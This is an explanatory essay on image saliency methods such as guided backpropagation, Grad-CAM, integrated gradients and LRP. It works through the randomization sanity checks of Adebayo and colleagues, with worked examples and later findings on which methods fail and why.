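# Whether saliency methods that fail sanity checks can still be used for model debugging and outlier detection

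## What saliency maps are and what the sanity checks ask of them

A saliency method scores each part of an input by its importance to a machine learning model's output. For an image, the parts are pixels, and the scores form a second image, the saliency map, in which high-scoring pixels are usually bright. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists other names for these maps, including sensitivity map, pixel attribution map and feature attribution. People use the maps to find out what a model relies on. If the map for a chest X-ray is bright over a hospital tag in the corner and dark over the lungs, something probably went wrong in training.

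In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of whether saliency maps depend at all on the model and its training data. Some widely used methods fail these tests, and the paper concludes that those methods are unfit for debugging models and for finding outliers (examples unlike the rest of the data). To judge that conclusion, we need to know what each method computes, because the methods differ a good deal.

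### The classifier and its gradient

An image classifier takes an image $x$, represented as a list of pixel values, and computes a score $S_c(x)$ for every class $c$, such as "gazelle" or "fireboat". It predicts the class with the highest score. The classifier computes these scores through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of neurons in the layer below by numbers called weights and adds up the results. Most of the networks discussed here then apply a function called ReLU, which keeps positive sums and changes negative ones to zero. Many of the layers are convolutional, which means they slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter produces a feature map that shows roughly where its pattern occurs.

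Training adjusts the network's weights until its scores fit the labels of the training images, so the weights store what the network has learned. The designer chooses the architecture (the number of layers and how they connect) before training starts.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, explained their saliency map by way of a linear model, $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$. Here the size of the weight $w_i$ directly measures how much pixel $i$ matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the coefficients of that function are the gradient:

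$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}$$

Each entry measures how much the class score would change if one pixel changed by a tiny amount. Backpropagation, which is also used to adjust the weights during training, computes all the entries in a single backward pass from the score to the pixels.

Gradient entries have signs, but the map of Simonyan and colleagues shows only absolute values and, for a color image, the largest one among the color channels. Whether dropping the sign helps depends on the data. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *SmoothGrad* that a white ball on a dark background would have a positive gradient and a dark ball on a bright background a negative one, though both are balls. They got clearer pictures from absolute values on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On handwritten digits that are always white, however, the sign carries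 information about the class. Keeping or dropping the sign matters a great deal when comparing two maps.

### Methods that rework the gradient

Gradient times input multiplies each gradient entry by the value of its pixel:

$$E_{\text{g}\times\text{i}}(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. In a linear model, the product $w_i x_i$ is exactly what pixel $i$ adds to the score, which is the reason to use it. The drawback is that the image itself also affects the map. If black has the value zero, a black ball is always zero in the map, however much the classifier relies on it. Smilkov and colleagues also noted that a sharp edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none there.

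Integrated gradients deals with a different weakness, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrated with a network of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would give the input no credit, although moving it from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy is to choose a baseline $\bar{x}$ that stands for the absence of a signal, usually a black image, and to add up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

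$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x-\bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x}))}{\partial x}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a credit of 1. This equals the change in output because integrated gradients satisfies what Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness, meaning that the scores of all pixels add up to the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline. For a linear model with a black baseline, integrated gradients is the same as gradient times input, so the image leaks into its map too.

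SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, averages maps over noisy copies of the image:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{E(x+\varepsilon_1) + E(x+\varepsilon_2) + \dots + E(x+\varepsilon_n)}{n}$$

Each $\varepsilon_k$ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$.

The idea behind SmoothGrad is that the gradient varies sharply between images that look identical to a person, so a local average is more meaningful than the value at one point. Noise of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values worked well on the images tested, and using more than about 50 copies changed the results little. The map $E$ inside the sum may come from the plain gradient or from another method. VarGrad, a related method, takes the variance over the noisy copies instead of the mean.

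### Methods that change the backward pass

Guided backpropagation is the method at the center of the dispute, and it differs from ordinary backpropagation only in how it treats ReLU units. Let $a$ be the sum that entered the unit when the network processed the image, and $R_{\text{out}}$ the signal that arrives at the unit from above on the way back. The signal that travels on toward the pixels is

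$$R_{\text{in}} = \mathbf{1}_{a>0}\,R_{\text{out}} \quad \text{(ordinary gradient)}, \qquad R_{\text{in}} = \mathbf{1}_{a>0}\,\mathbf{1}_{R_{\text{out}}>0}\,R_{\text{out}} \quad \text{(guided)}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Take a unit with $a=2$. If a signal of 0.5 arrives, both rules pass it on. If −0.5 arrives, the ordinary gradient passes on −0.5 and guided backpropagation passes on nothing. With $a=-1$ both rules block everything. An older method, Deconvnet, looks only at the sign of the arriving signal and ignores $a$, as the formulas in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) make plain.

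*Striving for Simplicity* (2014), which introduced guided backpropagation, explains that the extra condition removes negative signals, which belong to neurons that lower the activation one wants to visualize. Removing them makes the pictures much sharper. The paper acknowledges that the result is an "imputed" version of the gradient, so it no longer measures how the score responds to a small change in a pixel.

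Sharpness was also what Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, liked about guided backpropagation, but in a photograph of a cat and a dog they found that it gave nearly the same map for "tiger cat" as for "boxer". Their own method, Grad-CAM, works higher up in the network, on the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer. It averages the gradient of the class score over all $Z$ positions $(i,j)$ of a feature map to get one importance weight for that feature map, and then adds the feature maps up in proportion:

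$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E_{\text{GC}}(x) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The map shows where the network detects patterns that speak for the class. It separates the cat from the dog but is coarse, only 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges it to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, with the map from guided backpropagation:

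$$E_{\text{GGC}}(x) = E_{\text{GC}}(x) \odot E_{\text{GBP}}(x)$$

Grad-CAM thus decides the region, and guided backpropagation supplies all the fine detail within it.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gives up gradients and distributes the score itself. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output score as a stock of "relevance" and hand it down layer by layer, so that the total stays the same in every layer. In the simplest rule a neuron $k$ with relevance $R_k$ passes to each neuron $i$ below it a share in proportion to what $i$ contributed to its sum:

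$$R_{i\leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the output of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight connecting it to neuron $k$. If $k$ has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy, so LRP is a family of methods. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that one common variant, LRP-ε, is the same as gradient times input in ReLU networks without additive constants. Other variants treat positive and negative contributions differently, so a result for one variant may not apply to another.

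Two other methods, LIME and SHAP, use only the network's inputs and outputs. They hide parts of the image, record how the score changes, and fit a simple function to the results. SHAP approximates the Shapley value from game theory, which is a part's average contribution to the score over all possible orders of adding the parts.

### The two randomization checks

In both sanity checks, Adebayo and colleagues destroy something the network has learned and then look for a change in the saliency map. They keep the architecture and the test image the same.

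The weight randomization check replaces learned weights with random numbers. The cascading form starts with the layer nearest the output and works downward until no learned weights remain, computing a new map after every step. Another form randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others intact, which shows which layers a method depends on. The map should change when the weights do. For example, the gradient map of the two-pixel model $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ is $(w_1,w_2)$, so new weights necessarily give a new map.

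For the label randomization check, the experimenters shuffle the labels of the training images and train a second network of the same architecture until it matches the shuffled labels on more than 95 percent of those images. It can do this only by memorizing them, and on new images it does no better than chance. Its weights come from training, but the labels it learned have no true relation to the images. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanation stays the same after the shuffle, it explained nothing about how scan and diagnosis are related.

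A method fails one of these checks if its maps stay nearly the same, and passes if they change. A method is called invariant to a change in the model or data if the change leaves its output the same. An edge detector, which traces sharp transitions in an image, is the extreme case. It uses neither a model nor training data, so it is invariant to every change in either, yet its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps.

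### Measuring whether two maps are alike

"Nearly the same" needs a measure. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two pictures through small windows. For matching windows $u$ and $v$ it combines their mean brightness $\mu$, their variance $\sigma^2$ and the covariance $\sigma_{uv}$ between them:

$$\text{SSIM}(u,v)=\frac{(2\mu_u\mu_v+c_1)(2\sigma_{uv}+c_2)}{(\mu_u^2+\mu_v^2+c_1)(\sigma_u^2+\sigma_v^2+c_2)}$$

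The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero, and the index for the whole picture is the average over all windows. A value of 1 means the pictures are identical, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. Adebayo and colleagues also correlated histograms of the edge directions in the two maps, a measure known as HOG.

Rank correlation ignores the look of the picture and asks whether two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance. With $n$ pixels, no ties, and $d_i$ as the difference between the two ranks of pixel $i$, it is

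$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for equal ones. Suppose that four pixels score 0.9, −0.6, 0.3 and −0.1 in the map for the trained network, and 0.8, 0.5, −0.2 and −0.1 after randomization. Without the signs, both maps rank the pixels 1, 2, 3, 4, and the correlation is a perfect 1. With the signs, the ranks are 1, 4, 2, 3 in one map and 1, 2, 4, 3 in the other. The squared differences add up to 8, and the correlation drops to 0.2. Someone who looks only at brightness would call these maps the same, while someone who cares whether a pixel speaks for or against the class would call them very different. The same method can therefore pass by one measure and fail by another.

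Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet pictures with random noise to find out how unrelated maps score. On average, SSIM and both versions of the rank correlation were within 0.001 of zero. But Adebayo and colleagues set no cut-off for failure and say only that the maps should differ substantially. Clear failures are easy to recognize, but intermediate values are open to dispute.

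### The 2018 claim and the jobs it covers

In the abstract, Adebayo and colleagues call failing methods "inadequate for tasks that are sensitive to either data or model", such as debugging a model, finding outliers in a dataset, and explaining how the model has learned to get from inputs to outputs. In the introduction, they use the stronger word "incapable". They reason that a method can safely be rejected for a task if it has an invariance that is incompatible with what the task requires. Debugging depends on the weights, so they argue that a map that doesn't depend on the weights cannot help with it. They allow that a map that reflects only the architecture may still be useful where knowledge of the architecture is enough. They also describe the paper as a step toward more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". Whether their conclusion follows for every task they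 list is a separate question, because "debugging" and "outliers" each cover several different jobs.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) classifies bugs by where the fault lies. Data contamination is a defect in the training images or labels. The paper's example is a training set in which all birds appear against blue sky, so the network learns to associate sky with "bird". Sky is then a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. Model contamination is a defect in the weights, for instance when a code error accidentally resets some of them. Test-time contamination is a defect in the input when the model is used, such as an image that comes from a different source than the training data or that went through the wrong pre-processing.

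| Where the fault lies | Faults a tool should reveal | Related randomization check |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Spurious features, wrong labels | Label randomization, with all labels shuffled |
| Model | Weights reset or damaged | Weight randomization |
| Input at use | Unfamiliar or wrongly processed images | None |

Adebayo and colleagues note in the 2020 paper that the categories of data and model contamination include the two sanity checks of 2018. A fully randomized network is a severely damaged one, and shuffled labels are an extreme case of mislabeling. Outliers fall into two rows of the table, since a mislabeled or atypical training image is a fault in the training data, while an unfamiliar image seen after training is a fault in the input. The checks don't directly test for faults in the input, because both hold the input fixed and change the network.

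## Running the checks: which methods fail and why

The weight randomization check needs no new training, so it makes sense to run it first. The experimenter picks a set of test images, computes a map for each with the trained network, and saves these maps for comparison. The images and the class whose score the maps explain then stay the same throughout the check. Otherwise a map could change simply because it explains a different class.

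Next, the experimenter replaces the learned weights with random ones, starting from the top layer. Adebayo and colleagues drew the new weights from a normal distribution with its tails cut off, and got the same results with a uniform distribution. They randomized Inception v3, one of the networks they tested, block by block in 17 steps, because each block contains several sets of filters. They also reset the other variables that training had adjusted, such as the constants that neurons add to their sums. After each step, the experimenter computes new maps and measures their similarity to the saved ones using SSIM, HOG, and the rank correlation with and without signs, which gives one curve for each measure. If a curve drops at the first step, the map depends on the top layers. If it drops only toward the end, the map depends mainly on the layers near the pixels. If it never drops, the method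 fails by that measure.

Sign changes are also worth recording. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found that randomizing the last layer sometimes turned a map into its negative, so they compared the original map with both the new map and its inverse and kept the higher SSIM.

Because each step of the cascade includes the damage from earlier steps, the experimenter then restores all the trained weights and repeats the measurements with only one layer randomized at a time.

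The label randomization check comes last because it requires training a second network on shuffled labels. The experimenter records this network's accuracy on the training images and on new ones, to confirm that it has exceeded 95 percent training accuracy by memorization alone. The experimenter then generates saliency maps from both networks for the same test images and compares each pair using the same measures as before.

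### The results of 2018

Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight check on Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and on small networks trained on two simpler datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes). They ran the label check only on the small networks. One small network had two convolutional layers, and the other had only dense layers, in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the layer below. On MNIST, these networks classified 99.2 and 98.7 percent of the test images correctly.

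When Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's layers in the weight check, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed the same on every network and dataset, no matter how many layers were randomized. They also tried guided backpropagation on a network that estimates children's age from bone X-rays. The maps from the trained network and a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable.

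Integrated gradients and gradient times input pass the check for someone who uses the signs of the values in a map, but not for someone who looks only at where the map is bright. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, the shape of the bird was still visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized. SSIM, HOG and the rank correlation without signs all reflected the similarity to the original maps. But the rank correlation with signs fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

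Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM curve is at the top of the plot, with those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. This may be because Grad-CAM sets all negative values to zero. SSIM counts two black windows as identical, so large dark areas in both maps raise the score.

The label check gave similar results, but guided backpropagation failed it less completely. Its maps changed visibly when the network had learned shuffled labels, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and a person could easily have mistaken them for sensible explanations. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, many scores changed sign, but the digit remained easy to see.

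Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector. Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the maps most similar to that output, as measured by SSIM. They then blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges and computed the maps again. For guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the new maps looked much like the ones for the full photograph. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in the map for "bird" can easily conclude that the network relied on it, although an edge detector would have drawn that outline without any network.

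### When the image dominates the product

Gradient times input keeps its appearance because one of its two factors, the image, never changes. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrated this without a network by multiplying an image by two random vectors and comparing the products. In a six-pixel example, the first three pixels are bright, the last three are dark, and $u$ and $v$ are the gradients of two unrelated networks.

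| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image $x$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Random gradient $u$ | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.7 | −0.6 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Random gradient $v$ | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.8 | 0.7 |
| $x \odot u$ | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.7 | −0.06 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| $x \odot v$ | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.09 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

Without signs, the two gradients rank the pixels in unrelated orders. The squared rank differences add up to 36, so the correlation is $1-\frac{6\cdot 36}{6\cdot 35}\approx -0.03$. After multiplication by the image, the three bright pixels come first in both rankings, even though $v$ has its three largest entries on the dark pixels. The sum of squared differences falls to 4, and the correlation rises to 0.89. With the signs, the sum is 34 and the correlation is 0.03. The image determines which scores are large and the gradient determines which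 are positive, so a picture that shows only the size of the scores shows mostly the image. The effect is strongest where much of the image is exactly black, as in MNIST.

Integrated gradients also multiplies by the image, or more exactly by its difference from the baseline. For a linear model $f(x)=w\cdot x$, Adebayo and colleagues give the resulting map as $(x-\bar{x})\odot w/2$, but the factor of one half is a slip. The gradient of this model is $w$ at every point on the line from the baseline to the image, so the definition gives

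$$E_{\text{IG}}(x)=(x-\bar{x})\odot\int_0^1 w\,d\alpha=(x-\bar{x})\odot w$$

They integrated $w\alpha$ instead of $w$, which introduced a factor of one half. Completeness requires the scores to add up to $f(x)-f(\bar{x})=w\cdot(x-\bar{x})$, but with this factor they add up to half of that. The error does not affect the argument, since halving all scores changes neither their order nor the look of the map.

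### Edges from a single layer of filters

The gradient itself can also trace edges, even in a network that has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues showed this for a network that slides one filter $w$ of 3 by 3 weights across a gray image, applies ReLU and adds up the results:

$$l(x)=\sum_{i,j}\text{ReLU}\big((w*x)_{ij}\big)$$

Here $(w*x)_{ij}$ is the response of the filter at position $(i,j)$. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the response is at least zero and 0 where ReLU blocks it. A pixel affects only the nine responses around it, and only those with $a=1$ pass the effect on. Away from the border, the gradient is therefore

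$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine neighboring responses are on, and the pixel's brightness does not appear in the formula. In an evenly lit area the responses are either all on or all off, so the gradient is constant there. At an edge only some are on, and the gradient takes other values.

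A single row of pixels shows the effect. Suppose the filter has the random weights $w_{-1}=0.7$, $w_0=-0.5$ and $w_1=-0.4$, so the response at pixel $i$ is $0.7x_{i+1}-0.5x_i-0.4x_{i-1}$. Pixels up to the fourth have brightness 0.2, and the rest have brightness 1. The response is −0.04 in the dark part and −0.2 in the bright part, so ReLU sets both to zero. The response is positive only next to the edge, where it is 0.52 at pixel 4 and 0.12 at pixel 5. The formula then gives gradients of −0.4, −0.9, 0.2 and 0.7 for pixels 3 to 6 and zero elsewhere, so the map marks only the edge even though the weights are random.

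New weights would change the values along the edge, and this filter would miss an edge that runs from bright to dark. So gradient maps can pass the weight check. Adebayo and colleagues proved the effect only for one layer and suggested that "perhaps a similar principle applies" when layers are stacked.

### Why guided backpropagation copies the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved a stronger result for guided backpropagation. They start with a network that has one convolutional layer and random weights. It cuts the image into overlapping patches $y_j$, applies $N$ filters $w_i$ to each patch, and combines the results with weights $V_{ij}$ into the score for a class:

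$$S_c(x)=\sum_{i,j}V_{ij}\,\text{ReLU}(w_i\cdot y_j)$$

On the way back, guided backpropagation discards negative signals, so it replaces $V_{ij}$ with $\text{ReLU}(V_{ij})$. The map at the location of patch $j$ then receives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{ReLU}(V_{ij})\;\mathbf{1}_{w_i\cdot y_j>0}\;w_i$$

If there are many filters, this sum is close to $N$ times the average of its terms. Since $V$ and $w$ are independent, that average is the product of two simpler averages. The average of $\text{ReLU}(V_{ij})$ is a positive constant, because ReLU removes the negative values that would cancel the positive ones. The other average is taken over the filters that respond to the patch, which are the ones pointing roughly in the same direction as $y_j$. Their components perpendicular to $y_j$ cancel, leaving a positive multiple of $y_j$. Each patch therefore contributes a copy of itself, and together the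 copies approximately reproduce the original image, regardless of the class.

The ordinary gradient keeps the sign of $V_{ij}$, which averages to zero, so the copies cancel and only noise remains. The step that makes guided backpropagation sharp therefore also makes it reproduce the image.

The number of filters needed for a good copy grows with the size of the patch. For 3-by-3-pixel filters with three colors, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough for an error below 0.1. Experiments confirm that small patches matter as much as the discarded signals. With 256 random filters, guided backpropagation gave a recognizable picture of a cat. In a network with dense layers, where each neuron takes in the whole image, it gave only noise with 4,096 hidden neurons. Even with 70,000 neurons and a smaller image, the dense network produced a worse copy than a convolutional network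 with 64 filters. Deconvnet, the older method that also discards negative signals, gives noise in the simple network but copies the image once the network includes max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small area.

Training makes the copy selective. Trained filters in the first layer respond mostly to edges, so patches without edges drop out, and higher layers remove more patches. Nie and colleagues argue that the dense layers then add little, because the neurons of the first dense layer all send back nearly the same picture. Their direct evidence for this is thin, since it covers only two randomly chosen neurons, whose incoming weights had similar histograms but could still be arranged very differently. A test on 10,000 ImageNet images supports the conclusion better. They computed maps for two random classes per image, and the two maps differed far less with guided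 backpropagation than with the gradient.

They also randomized parts of VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers followed by three dense ones. Randomizing the dense layers barely changed the guided backpropagation map, but randomizing the convolutional layers changed it noticeably. In a fully random VGG-16, the map reproduced every fine detail of the photograph, while in the trained network much of the background was missing. Randomizing only the first convolutional layer made the map blurry. On this network, guided backpropagation therefore depends on the convolutional filters but hardly at all on the dense layers that decide between classes. Adebayo and colleagues had reported complete invariance, and the difference could matter to someone looking for damaged weights.

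### Why some forms of LRP lose the class

Layer-wise relevance propagation hands the score down through the network in shares. One popular variant, which Sixt and colleagues call the $z^+$-rule, considers only positive contributions. If $a_i$ is the output of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ its weight to neuron $k$ above, the share that $i$ receives from $k$ is

$$Z^+_{ik}=\frac{\max(a_i w_{ik},\,0)}{\sum_h \max(a_h w_{hk},\,0)}$$

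The shares of one layer form a matrix $Z^+_l$. The method multiplies the relevance $v$ at the top by each layer's matrix in turn until it reaches the pixels, so the map is $Z^+_1 Z^+_2\cdots Z^+_L\,v$. The method fails because none of these matrices has a negative entry.

Take two neurons per layer, and suppose that the matrix is the same in every layer:

$$Z^+=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.4\\0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

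If all the relevance starts at the first neuron, the two neurons in the layer below receive 0.70 and 0.30 of it. If it starts at the second, they receive 0.40 and 0.60. After two layers, the splits are 0.61 and 0.39 for the first start and 0.52 and 0.48 for the second. After four layers, they are 0.575 and 0.425 against 0.567 and 0.433, so the starting neuron makes almost no difference.

Sixt and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Multiplying by a matrix without negative entries mixes its columns in positive proportions, so the results always lie between the original columns, in a cone that gets narrower with every layer. In the limit, the whole product becomes a matrix of rank 1, which means that all its columns point in the same direction $c$. Such a matrix has the form $c\gamma^{T}$, and for any starting relevance $v$

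$$c\gamma^{T}v=(\gamma\cdot v)\,c$$

The factor $\gamma\cdot v$ is a single number, so it can scale the map or reverse its sign but cannot move relevance from one pixel to another. The possible change of sign explains the reversed maps that Sixt and colleagues saw when they randomized the last layer. The proof requires the sequence of matrices to approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. Dense layers meet these conditions. With small filters, the columns for distant places in the image barely overlap, and convergence is slower. Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the class can still have some influence on the map, but it is often tiny. On VGG-16, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in the same photograph were practically identical.

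The theorem covers the $z^+$-rule, which Deep Taylor decomposition and Excitation Backprop also use. Sixt and colleagues have measurements but no complete proof for several related methods. They tested VGG-16, the deeper ResNet-50 and a small network on 200 images each, and found that LRP also converged with the most common setting that includes negative contributions. Guided backpropagation fails for a different reason, which Nie and colleagues had found. LRP-ε avoids convergence to the extent that it equals gradient times input, because the ordinary gradient multiplies matrices with entries of both signs and so does not converge. However, the input image can still dominate the resulting saliency map.

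Among the methods with a modified backward pass, only DeepLIFT passed. It distributes the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for a reference image. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but each can affect the other as they propagate back toward the input. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged like the other methods, which supports their view that negative relevance prevents convergence.

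### Recent failures and other kinds of models

Methods with the same weakness continue to appear. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) split a trained ReLU network into two networks without negative weights. Subtracting one network's output from the other's gives exactly the original output. Their method, SplitLRP, applies LRP to both networks. To check it, they randomized the last three layers of VGG-16 and compared the maps before and after.

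| Method | HOG | Rank correlation, with signs | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.188 | 0.416 | 0.353 |
| Gradient times input | 0.313 | 0.082 | 0.621 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.303 | 0.102 | 0.584 |
| Deconvnet | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.481 |
| SplitLRP (four versions) | 0.994 to 0.998 | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.446 to 0.562 |

SplitLRP and Deconvnet ranked the pixels in nearly the same order with and without the learned top layers. SSIM alone would have hidden this, because integrated gradients changed less than SplitLRP by that measure. Zimmermann and Loho attribute the nearly unchanged order to the very large gradients that arise when no weight is negative. The theorem of Sixt and colleagues suggests a second cause, because LRP on non-negative weights and outputs produces the kind of matrices that converge. Zimmermann and Loho also describe two related methods, SplitCAM and SplitGrad, as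 more sensitive to the weights than all the older methods they tested. Their own figures support this only for SSIM, since the rank correlation for some versions of the new methods stayed as high as 0.7.

A saliency map can stay similar even when the calculation behind it has changed. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) treats LRP as a process that sends relevance from the output to the pixels along many paths, and measures how far randomization shifts the distribution over these paths. The shift was large from the first randomized layer on and soon reached about the level found between two fully random networks. The maps changed much less. After full randomization, a version of LRP that weighs positive and negative contributions separately kept a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original map on ViT-B/16, an image classifier that uses attention between patches instead of convolution.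 LRP-ε kept 0.341 on VGG-16. The learned weights do affect the calculation in these cases, but much of their effect disappears when the contributions of all paths are summed for each pixel, and it cannot be recovered from the finished map alone.

SmoothGrad maps changed substantially in the 2018 label check, but the method did less well in a recent weight check. Saini and Manikandan (2026), in *FedXCrop*, tested it on a network that recognizes crop diseases from leaf photographs with 99.4 percent accuracy. After they randomized the final classification layer, SmoothGrad maps still had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the originals. The correlation was 0.81 after they randomized the next block, and fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only when they continued toward the input. Grad-CAM dropped to 0.39 at the first step and later to between 0.15 and 0.18. Saini and Manikandan conclude that SmoothGrad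 partly fails. The test used only 40 images, all of apple leaves, and the maps showed absolute values, so it could not detect changes in sign. Still, the result fits the idea that much of a gradient map comes from the input image and the lower layers when its signs are dropped.

The outcome also depends on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the checks to networks that find objects in a photograph and draw a box around each, so the maps had to explain the position of the box as well as the class. They tested guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on three detectors. For the weight check, they scored the maps by eye on six criteria, such as whether the texture changed and whether the random network's map looked like the output of an edge detector. Each of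 the four methods got the top score of 7 on EfficientDet-D0, the newest detector, and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, integrated gradients got 5 and guided backpropagation only 1.

Guided backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0 because this detector contains no ReLU units, which makes the method identical to the ordinary gradient. On Faster R-CNN, randomization produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps, and SSIM remained high even when the pattern moved. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the detector matters more than the saliency method, but 15 images and a visual score are weak evidence for that. They also report in the results that all methods pass the weight check, but in the conclusion that only EfficientDet-D0 passes. No method failed their label check, which used sonar images of marine debris and a version of SSD. A result for guided backpropagation on Inception v3 therefore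 does not establish how the method behaves on another network, so each model needs its own checks.

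## Telling a bad method from a bad check

A method can fail a randomization check even though its maps depend on the model, and it can pass even though its maps are worthless. LIME computes its maps only from the network's inputs and outputs, so they depend on the network. Yet *Playing the Network Backward* reports that LIME maps for VGG-16 kept a HOG correlation of 0.864 with the originals after full randomization, while the rank correlation without signs fell to 0.257. LIME takes the borders of the segments it hides from the photograph, so these borders appear in every map, whatever the segments' scores. A map of freshly drawn random numbers passes because it looks different after every change of weights, yet it contains no information about the weights.

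### Images on which a random network gets the right map

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of images can make a sound method fail the weight randomization check. An MNIST image contains only a white digit on a black background, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. A network with random weights may also respond more to the digit than to the background, in which case its correct map highlights the digit too. The method then fails the check because the two maps are similar, even though both are correct. The same could happen with ImageNet photographs, because they tend to show one centered object.

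They put the argument in the form of a causal graph with four variables: the task, the image, the model (trained or random) and the saliency map. The image and the model determine the map. The task determines what the trained model has learned, and also which images the tester uses. It can therefore influence the map by two routes, through the model and through the image, and Yona and Greenfeld call this confounding. Their remedy is to compare the trained and random networks over all tasks $t$ in which the image $x$ could occur:

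$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t \Pr(T=t\mid X=x)\,\big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)$$

Here $M_t$ is the network trained on task $t$, $M'$ is the random network, and $S$ is the map. Adebayo and colleagues' check is the special case with only ordinary classification tasks.

The argument holds if it is based on differences between tasks. Training affects the map more in some tasks than in others, and a tester who uses only centered single objects may be measuring that effect where it is smallest. Calling this confounding is not quite right, because the check compares two maps of the same image, so the image cannot confound the comparison.

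To show that the task matters, Yona and Greenfeld designed three tasks in which a trained network has to look somewhere a random one has no reason to prefer:

- **Half-deleted digits.** They deleted the bottom half of about half of the MNIST digits and trained a network to tell damaged digits from intact ones. On an intact digit, the guided backpropagation map for this network differed clearly from the random network's map.
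- **Digits with added shapes.** They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify the addition and another the digit, each with 99 percent accuracy. The maps highlighted the shape for one network and the digit for the other, and neither looked like the random network's map.
- **Pairs of ImageNet images.** They placed two small pictures next to each other, one from a group of five classes that included espresso and one from a group that included baboon. The label always came from the first group, and the position varied. After fine-tuning, a ResNet-18 reached about 77 percent accuracy, and its maps marked only the espresso. A random ResNet-18 and a pretrained one without fine-tuning gave maps that marked both pictures.

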